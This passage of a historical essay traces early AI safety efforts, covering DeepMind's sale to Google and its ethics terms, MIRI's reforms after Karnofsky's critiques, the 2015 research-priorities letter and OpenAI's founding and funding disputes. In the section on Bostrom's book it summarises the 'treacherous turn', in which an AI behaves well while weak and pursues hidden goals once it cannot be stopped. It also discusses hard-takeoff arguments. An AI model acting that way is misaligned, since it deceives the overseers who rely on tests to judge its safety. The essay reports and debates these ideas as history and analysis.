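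DeepMind's work on the board game Go owed less to the futurists than to David Silver, a friend of Hassabis from Cambridge who had studied computer Go for his doctorate in Alberta. The futurists gave the founders an audience and early money, and Legg brought a long-standing concern about superintelligence. But DeepMind's methods came mainly from machine learning and neuroscience, and Hassabis would very probably have wanted to build general AI even if he had never heard of the Extropians.

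Before the sale, commercial concerns had little effect on DeepMind's research. Observers thought the company was considering AI for social games as a first product, but it had not established a substantial business. After the sale, its researchers also worked on Google's products and operations. In 2016 they reported cutting the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, and their speech software later gave Google's digital assistant a more natural voice.

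### The sale and its safety terms

Google announced the purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014. Press reports put the price between $500 million and about $650 million. According to *Book review*, Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis rejected the offer after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who seemed about as excited by virtual reality and 3D printing as by AI.

Musk boasted about his investment in DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have drawn Page's attention to the company and helped lead to its sale. When Musk learned of Google's interest, he tried to stop the sale and buy DeepMind himself. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. He was also tired of raising money and seems to have accepted less control to get more time for science.

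The founders asked for safeguards. Hodson reported that DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. According to 9to5Google's summary of his article, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Hassabis said publicly that the deal also barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. DeepMind kept its base in London.

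These terms are the strongest evidence that worries about superintelligence affected a company's decisions. A firm that expected AI to remain an ordinary software product would have had little reason to negotiate over who would own an AGI. The worry can be traced to the negotiations through Legg, who had written about it for years. But the demand for oversight did not come only from futurists, because Suleyman, the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, cared about a broader range of harms.

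The agreement also had a weakness in that it depended on someone deciding that a system was AGI, which people define in different ways. If DeepMind had built a system that could do most office work but could not run a laboratory, Google could have called it a valuable product that was too narrow to count as AGI, while the board could have said that it qualified. Neither company has published the contract, and Hodson's source for it was anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell who would have settled such a dispute.

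### Attempts at outside oversight

The ethics board seems to have met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among the guests. Four months later, both were backing OpenAI, a new competitor to Google. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed they had pretended to listen to DeepMind's plans in good faith and then used what they heard against him. Suitable outside members for such a board were hard to find, because in 2015 few powerful people outside Google took AGI seriously, and some of those who did wanted to build it themselves.

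DeepMind's founders then sought more independence for the whole company. In 2015, Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which would hold several separate businesses. The founders discussed making DeepMind one of them but did not get the autonomy they wanted. DeepMind's only large source of income was its parent, and Google increasingly wanted AI for its own products. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was more interested in nearer-term results. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin were more interested in the long-term goal but less involved in running the company.

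Business Insider later reported that DeepMind's leaders told employees about a more ambitious plan at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017. DeepMind would become a "global interest company", with a legal structure resembling a non-profit's and a duty to serve the public as well as its funder. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control technology as powerful as what they hoped to build. They were asking Google to keep paying for the research while giving up much of its control over the results.

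Meanwhile, DeepMind's health business was trying a smaller experiment in oversight. In 2015 the company agreed to develop an app for the Royal Free hospital trust in London to alert doctors to kidney injuries. The trust gave it access to about 1.6 million patients' records, and in 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law by doing so. In 2016 DeepMind had appointed an unpaid panel of independent reviewers, who could examine its health work and publish their findings. In their 2018 report they asked for more clarity about DeepMind's relationship with Alphabet. That November Google announced it would take over the app, and the panel ended.

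The panel could publish criticism, but it could not stop Google from taking over the business it was reviewing. In October 2017, DeepMind also created an "ethics and society" unit, which *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) says was meant to study the impact of new technologies on society. Its outside advisers included Nick Bostrom, a founder of the World Transhumanist Association. The unit was a research group and could not overrule Google.

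DeepMind's accounts help explain why the founders could not get the larger deal. In 2019 the company lost about £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off a £1.1 billion debt. DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Alphabet. If Google had refused to fund an independent DeepMind, the founders would have needed to find hundreds of millions of pounds a year elsewhere and persuade researchers to leave with them. Later companies raised such sums, but in 2017 nobody had yet shown that an independent AGI laboratory could do so.

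DeepMind's history fits Haas's expectation that experts matter less once power is at stake. Google gave up very little by promising an ethics board control over AGI in 2014, when AGI seemed remote. By 2021 AI was central to Google's business, and the same promise would have meant giving up something valuable.

In April 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the negotiations had ended without an agreement. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

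## 2010 to 2015: Safety organisations seek academic standing

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who could bargain with Google over who would control an AGI, organisations outside the companies had no leverage. They had little money and few staff with a record in AI research, and many people laughed at their subject.

### Four ways to deal with the people building AGI

An organisation that fears AGI can try to build it first. This makes sense only if the organisation can be faster and more careful than everyone else, and it adds another competitor to the race. Urging the builders to stop delays AGI if nearly all of them comply, but may antagonise them if they don't. Advising them works only if they want advice, and it can make a dangerous project look respectable. The remaining option is to develop a theory of safe AI separately and hope the theory fits whatever the builders eventually make.

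The Singularity Institute started in 2000 with a plan to build an AI. After Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger of AI, he put theory first but still intended to build it afterwards. The institute did not always follow this order. In 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, and Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute. The institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus.

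The Singularity Institute's leaders did not campaign for a ban on AI research. In the comments on his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser explained that nuclear weapons need rare material that inspectors can track, whereas AI research needs only "a few computers". He added that nobody could easily tell whether a program was dangerous, and that the military and commercial rewards were too large. The point about computers is weaker now that companies train the most capable models in huge data centres full of specialised chips.

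FHI combined theory with advice and never set out to build an AGI. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, and it worked in a similar way. Neither organisation changed its basic approach in these years, though FHI put more effort into reaching the public from about 2012. The Singularity Institute changed much more, partly because sympathetic critics repeatedly found fault with it.

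### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote on his blog about his AI project. Readers influenced by the institute replied that they hoped it would fail, because otherwise he might kill everyone. One compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, responded to the claim behind these comments: anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for this claim anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

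1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself so fast that people cannot stop it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts without a provably friendly design will probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

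Goertzel agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity but saw no good argument that it was likely to. He found the first premise fairly plausible. Against the second, he pointed out that human values had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress until then. He had no strong view on the fourth premise.

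If a reader accepts the first premise and gives each of the others a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 22% chance of being right. That is well short of "very probably", but still an enormous risk. Goertzel's doubts therefore weaken the claim that AGI is deadly by default much more than they weaken the case for working on safety.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. Any proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which physicists may revise, and nobody knew how to define "safety" as a precise mathematical goal. He proposed first building simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue or pause with much better evidence. This is reasonable if the simple systems are too weak to take off, so the disagreement depends mostly on the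 third premise. Goertzel also objected to waiting. He told those who would avoid building AGI "you're killing my grandma", because AGI could help cure diseases.

### Karnofsky's objections

In mid-2010, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell with a colleague, wrote on its blog that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. Supporters argued that even a small reduction in existential risk would outweigh almost anything else a charity could do. Karnofsky was wary of what he called "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone describes enormous stakes with no real evidence, and the listener feels obliged to pay because he cannot say exactly how improbable the story is.

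The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that a voter in an American swing state may have a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting is not a Pascal's mugging. He thought that a one in 10 million chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would also be worth paying for. That is an expected reduction of one in a billion, or about seven lives among the seven billion people then alive. Karnofsky had no objection to small probabilities that he could trust, but he could not put the institute's chance of success above any threshold.

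He pursued the question in a May 2011 exchange with Tallinn, which GiveWell published. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", meaning at least 10%, and compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to anything people built, and that trying to defuse the bomb might set it off.

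A year later, on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky posted a long critique on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. He first imagined that the institute had built an AGI with a proof of friendliness, and that 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory before risking the world on it. This is a strong objection to building the AI first, but a weaker one to theoretical work that other people could test and correct.

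Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows the user the result. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route but does not drive the car. He thought an AGI could also work as a tool, and that people could use it to study safety before they built any agent.

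Tallinn had already answered in the 2011 exchange that anyone could connect the tool to a simple program that kept asking it what to do next and then did it. His example was a program that asked which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Yudkowsky argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool would not make its mathematics much easier to get right. Another reader, a systems administrator, said he routinely turned programs that answered questions into programs that acted, to save himself work. Companies later did much the same with language models. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to release a dangerous agent would probably ignore a theory of friendliness too, so the right defence was security.

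Third, Karnofsky thought the institute was relying on one specific picture of the future. For example, specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any earlier theory of friendliness would be useless. He estimated a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the institute as an organisation. Its supporters often pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had seen no statement from either man endorsing its specific views. Staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, without the achievements to show it. The theft in 2009 had cost more than a fifth of that year's budget. Much of the staff's work also had little to do with AI. In notes on an interview with the institute, Karnofsky (2011) recorded that its president was planning a panel of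 experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet. He concluded that donors would help the institute's mission more by withholding money than by giving it.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Muehlhauser had no management experience when he became director, so he read what experts advised, asked people who had solved the same problem, and did as they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before.

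Some reforms began before Muehlhauser joined the staff in September 2011. The institute's strategic plan dates from that August, and Muehlhauser gave a colleague hired in 2009 most of the credit for combining its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. By the time the institute replied to Karnofsky, it was also looking for a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its finances. The reforms had therefore begun before Karnofsky's post of May 2012, although he had been raising similar complaints since 2010. The post probably added pressure, because many of the institute's donors read LessWrong.

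The institute gave up its old name when it sold the Summit, and it chose a neutral replacement, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", with academics in mind. According to MIRI (2013), researchers it consulted said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

That April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. It left most outreach to FHI and CSER, whose prestige it could not match. Many academics rejected the assumptions behind work on long-term AI strategy, but a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without caring about superintelligence. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

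One of the problems was what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an AI that acts only when it can prove the action is safe and is designing an improved successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the AI must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, implies that a consistent formal system of the kind such an AI would use cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The AI therefore cannot simply approve a successor that reasons as it does, even if the successor is sound.

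MIRI's leaders still disagreed somewhat about the purpose of this research. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records Yudkowsky saying that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". Muehlhauser gave more weight to attracting very able people and getting a hearing in universities. He did not expect MIRI to build most of a Friendly AI itself.

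Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether a Friendly AI could safely include a neural network for vision, of the kind he expected Google to build within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky had no objection if the network only supplied perceptions, but he worried about such methods choosing actions, especially if they controlled how the system changed itself. The systems that later became powerful were large neural networks throughout, so Amodei had identified a serious risk in MIRI's plan, namely that its theorems might describe a kind of AI that nobody built.

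### How the subject became acceptable

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014) reported that AI researchers had begun to ask what technical work on AI safety they and their students could do. MIRI attributed this partly to FHI, CSER and the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), led by the physicist Max Tegmark. It also credited Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had been discussing the subject at conferences. Interest was therefore growing before Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer.

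Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the book drew largely on ideas from people at MIRI and FHI. Bostrom turned arguments from email lists and blogs into an academic monograph that researchers could cite and dispute. He also answered people who wanted to rely on experiments by describing a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and pursues its own goals once they no longer can. If this is possible, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, which is a problem for Goertzel's plan to study early systems and for Karnofsky's wish to test before building. But the argument requires an AI that can understand its situation and hide its aims, and simpler systems might show signs of trouble before that.

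Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015, he attended a private conference in Puerto Rico with leading AI builders from universities and companies, as well as economists, lawyers and ethicists. FLI organised it with CSER, and Tallinn paid for it, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) states that the organisers excluded the press and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's statements without permission. Researchers could therefore discuss superintelligence without worrying about being quoted in a newspaper.

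The conference led to an open letter, which more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", states that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and refers to "potential pitfalls". The letter does not use the words AGI, superintelligence or extinction, forecast when human-level AI might arrive, or ask anyone to slow down.

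This wording attracted people who otherwise disagreed widely. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both signed, as did all three founders of DeepMind, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later became a prominent critic of fears about AI takeover. The letter is an example of what Wang calls a boundary object. A signature shows that someone thought research on safe AI was respectable, but it is little evidence of whether they feared superintelligence.

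A longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), accompanied the letter and gives its full argument. Most of it covers jobs, the law on driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the engineering of reliable software. It explains that a proof about an AI has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ". The system can still cause harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ is not what people want. The second problem is the old worry about badly chosen goals, which the paper illustrates with a household example rather than a global catastrophe. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again.

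Human-level AI appears only in the later section on long-term research. Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible chance of success justifies modest spending, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Their argument avoids Karnofsky's "mugging" because the spending is small and the case for it doesn't rely on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. The same section brings a problem that Friendly AI researchers had worked on into a mainstream research agenda. Self-modifying systems have difficulty verifying similar systems, which is the problem behind MIRI's Löbian obstacle.

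On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants. He said he agreed with the "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. By July, 37 research groups had received shares of about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, the funder that had grown out of GiveWell, according to Fortune (2015). FHI and CSER were to share £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, would soon reverse much of his earlier view.

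The first signatures came before the announcement of the gift, so money alone does not explain them. The field had also examined such concerns itself in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for AAAI, the main association of AI researchers. But the futurist network did much to bring these people together in 2015, since Tallinn funded the meeting, Bostrom had written the book, and Dewey of FHI helped write the research agenda.

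### Did transhumanists recast their optimism as safety?

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that the turn to safety was a deliberate strategy. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' libertarian politics and boundless optimism embarrassed transhumanists who wanted to be taken seriously. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the movement to stress safety and fairness. On this account, transhumanists then began promoting the same technologies both as a means of saving lives and as a source of dangers that only careful development could avert. Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for this programme.

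The strategy is supposed to work by "inoculation". People seem responsible if they admit a technology's dangers before their critics do, and this gives them a claim to manage those dangers. Everyone then discusses how to build AGI safely and stops asking whether to build it at all.

A simpler explanation is that some transhumanists came to believe AI was dangerous. In that case, they should have voiced doubts to each other first and made sacrifices to act on them. If safety was mainly a matter of presentation, caution should have appeared first in texts for outsiders, while insiders stayed hopeful among themselves.

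The dates mostly suggest that Yudkowsky changed his mind rather than followed a publicity strategy. He published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, before Hughes gave his advice. Yet the institute's appeals to donors in 2002, which Gleiberman quotes, still offered superintelligence as a solution to cancer and world hunger. The institute's fundraising was therefore more optimistic than its founder's technical writing, the reverse of what a publicity strategy would produce. Neither explanation fits Bostrom neatly. In 1996 he was already warning other Extropians that a malicious superintelligence could annihilate humanity, and he wanted a posthuman future both before and after that.

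The institute's later conduct also fits poorly with a plan to promote AGI. It stopped supporting OpenCog, and its followers accused Goertzel, a fellow transhumanist, of risking mass murder. Some transhumanists disliked the new emphasis on risk. In 2015 the sociologist Steve Fuller complained on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat rather than an opportunity.

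Gleiberman is right that the goal survived. Bostrom said in 2015 that never developing machine intelligence would be "a huge tragedy", and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a loss comparable to extinction by AGI. Both views follow from Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. But the Trojan horse comparison doesn't fit, because both men stated their views openly.

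MIRI's plans of 2013 and 2014 show that safety organisations chose names, topics and spokesmen partly for their prestige. But in 2015, when they most needed to win over AI researchers, FLI and its allies left extinction out of the letter. Gleiberman's theory treats alarm as a way to sell the technology, but the organisers toned it down to win support for the research.

Gleiberman also argues that the movement treats AGI as inevitable and stopping as wrong. Muehlhauser's 2012 comments about bans fit this description, but later positions do not. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), a reader weighs MIRI's push for cooperation to halt AI progress against faster work on mind uploading, which shows that someone can take both transhumanist goals and a halt seriously. In 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad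 scientific agreement that it would be safe.

Part of Gleiberman's case holds regardless of anyone's motives, because even a sincere warning that AGI would be immensely powerful can persuade rich people that they should control it. Musk paid for safety research in January 2015 and by December was backing a new laboratory to compete with Google.

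## 2015 to 2018: OpenAI is founded to compete with Google in the name of safety

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, emailed Musk about AI. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing it, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers could earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

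The email became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in April 2026. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, lists court exhibits by date, along with emails OpenAI released in its own defence. These documents are better evidence of motive than anything the founders have said since. Still, Altman had a reason to stress the threat from Google, because he was asking for help from Musk, who was rich and had said publicly that AI frightened him.

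A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. Seven to ten researchers would start work on the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied the same day that he agreed with all of it. He had therefore already agreed to help start a rival to DeepMind when he attended the meeting of its ethics board that August.

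### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a more personal reason in court. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk said Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia and did not seem to take the risks seriously.

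Larry Page and Elon Musk argued about AI at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which summarises a New York Times report. In that report, Page described a future in which people merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence compete for resources until the best one wins. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the argument to 2013.

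Max Tegmark of FLI, like Musk, has described Page's opinions. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes Page making a "passionate" case that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Tegmark also recalls Page using the insult, but Musk is the only source for the claim that it led to OpenAI.

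The dates only weakly support his account. Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015, four days after he accepted Altman's plan, so unless the birthday party took place early, the quarrel came after the decision. If Isaacson's date is right, the quarrel came about two years before the decision, and in between Musk tried to buy DeepMind and paid for safety research. Altman also made the first written proposal, in an email that mentioned Google but not Page. The quarrel may have made Musk more hostile to Google, but he probably would have backed a competitor without it.

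Musk's fear of Google's AI work is much better documented. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This may be a hostile description of Hassabis's belief that a single project without close rivals would be safest. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also a founder, wrote that they too worried Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". The published emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted one.

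### The argument for building AGI first

The founders' argument, pieced together from the emails and launch interviews, was roughly as follows. Someone will build AGI regardless of what others do. Whoever builds it first may gain enormous power and will decide how much care to take. Google is likely to be first, and no single company should have that much power. A new laboratory with better motives can catch up, and its arrival will not make other developers so much less careful that the benefit is lost.

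Altman did not explain in his email why he thought AGI was unstoppable, though Muehlhauser had defended a similar view in 2012. The claim that whoever builds AGI first gains enormous power is most plausible if AI improves very suddenly. Yet the remedy the founders proposed in public seems to assume that it won't. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy at the launch that "many, many AIs" would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Hanson had told the Extropians nearly the same thing in 1996, and Bostrom had replied that one machine might get too far ahead for the others to restrain it. Nothing in the record shows that Altman got the idea from Hanson.

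Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was read by many rationalists, sided with Bostrom. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who will not. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. The best hope is that the most talented researchers all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his research, as OpenAI planned to, Dr. Amoral can copy it and switch on his own AI while Dr. Good is still testing. Alexander granted that sharing AI widely made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. But he thought the founders had not shown that a monopoly on AI would be bad enough to justify the risk of sharing it if progress was fast or control was hard.

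An unnamed correspondent sent the post to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever answered on 2 January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though he still favoured sharing everything in the short term to help recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The founders kept this only partly private. In March, Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that giving away research might not be the best approach in the longer term.

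Sutskever's answer addresses the danger of publishing, but a secretive laboratory can also start a race. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another critique from the rationalist community, argued that DeepMind was more dangerous with a credible close competitor than it was alone.

A rough calculation shows that founding a safer rival to Google could still increase the total risk of disaster. Let p be the chance that Google's AGI causes a disaster if Google has no close rival. A new laboratory has a chance q of finishing first, and its own AGI carries a risk r. Competition raises Google's risk to p′. The total risk is then qr + (1 − q)p′, and founding the laboratory helps only if this is less than p. Suppose p is 20%, r is 10% and q is 30%. The laboratory is half as dangerous as Google, but founding it increases the total risk if competition raises Google's risk above about 24%. If q is only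 5%, the total risk increases if competition raises Google's risk by little more than half a percentage point. The laboratory's own risk may also rise as it hurries to keep up.

The founders had two reasonable replies. First, other companies were already investing heavily in AI, so OpenAI might have added little to the race. Alexander had heard that several teams were moving faster than anyone expected, and wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation". Second, the calculation leaves out the danger that someone would use a perfectly controllable AGI to seize power. Even safety researchers disagreed about how to weigh these dangers. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis for FLI, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

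Others questioned the founders' right to make such choices. The philosopher Patrick Lin asked who would define a "good outcome for all" and pointed out that some of OpenAI's backers had libertarian views that the public might not share (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). Altman's June 2015 plan had proposed that he, Musk and three other wealthy men would decide this.

### Founders, donors and the billion dollars

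OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. None of its founding members came from MIRI, FHI or CSER. Sutskever, the research director, had worked at Google since it bought the company he started with Hinton. Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba were also machine learning researchers. Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same job at the payments company Stripe. Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata were engineers, and Trevor Blackwell had co-founded Y Combinator.

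OpenAI's links to safety and futurist circles came mainly through its co-chairs and donors. Musk had invested in DeepMind and paid for FLI's research grants, and Thiel had supported both DeepMind and the Singularity Institute. Altman came from the start-up world, but he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015, according to a comment under *OpenAI Email Archives*. Brockman wrote on his blog that an essay by Turing had first drawn him to AI, and that Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI" at a dinner in August 2015.

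In September 2017, on a private call about what legal form OpenAI should take, Sutskever suggested that a new company's mission should be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", according to Brockman's notes. Existential risk was Bostrom's subject, and "friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for the solution. The notes are unusually direct evidence that the futurists' ideas had reached a leading machine learning researcher, though they do not show that these ideas were why he joined OpenAI.

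The mission also helped OpenAI hire. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. The founding team's salaries went up by $100,000, to $275,000. That was still far less than the roughly $1.25 million a year that Facebook had verbally offered Zaremba, who turned it down. Some researchers evidently cared about more than salary, although OpenAI also offered shares and the chance to work with other very good researchers.

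OpenAI (2015) announced that its funders had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but three weeks before the announcement Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided.

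OpenAI received far less. By its own count, reported in Fortune (2024), it received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, including Open Philanthropy. Reports from the trial put Musk's share at about $38 million, less than 4% of the $1 billion he had promised to guarantee. In February 2016, Altman asked for $20 million a year for three years, according to an index of the exhibits by The Tech Emails Files.

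Other people named in the announcement gave little or nothing at first. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complains that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that people listed on the website had not contributed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a copy of The Verge's trial coverage, reports that Brockman told a prospective donor he was giving $100,000 but did not give it. The pledge made OpenAI look like a serious rival to Google, but the donations were not enough to fund one.

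### The disputes over money and control

The shortage became serious in 2017, when OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2. In June Sutskever explained to Musk why a small laboratory could no longer keep up. A large computer cluster had once given its owner only the modest advantage of running more experiments at the same time. Engineers had since learned to link hundreds of chips for a single experiment, so a rich laboratory could run experiments 100 times bigger in about the same time. In July Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's stock of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion, a limit more than 70 times what OpenAI ever raised in donations. He also thought that within about four years, each overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI".

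Musk and the others agreed that summer that a for-profit company was probably the next step. The day OpenAI's program beat leading players one-on-one, he wrote, "This is the triggering event." In September, according to OpenAI (2024), he registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk's later complaint that his co-founders had turned a charity into a business needs qualifying, because he had been willing to add a business on his own terms.

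Those terms included 50% to 60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's go-between. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. Once the board grew to 16 people, he would appoint a quarter of them.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they did not trust this promise. They wrote that he said he did not want to control AGI but had shown in the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. OpenAI was meant to prevent an AGI dictatorship, they argued, so it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. In the same email they asked Altman why he needed the title of chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had distracted them from the question of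 control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman also testified about the remark on children. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit.

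Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, the move to a for-profit had annoyed Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which funded AI safety work. She said Altman had suggested that Karnofsky might offer substantially more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit, and had mentioned a figure of $100 million. Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

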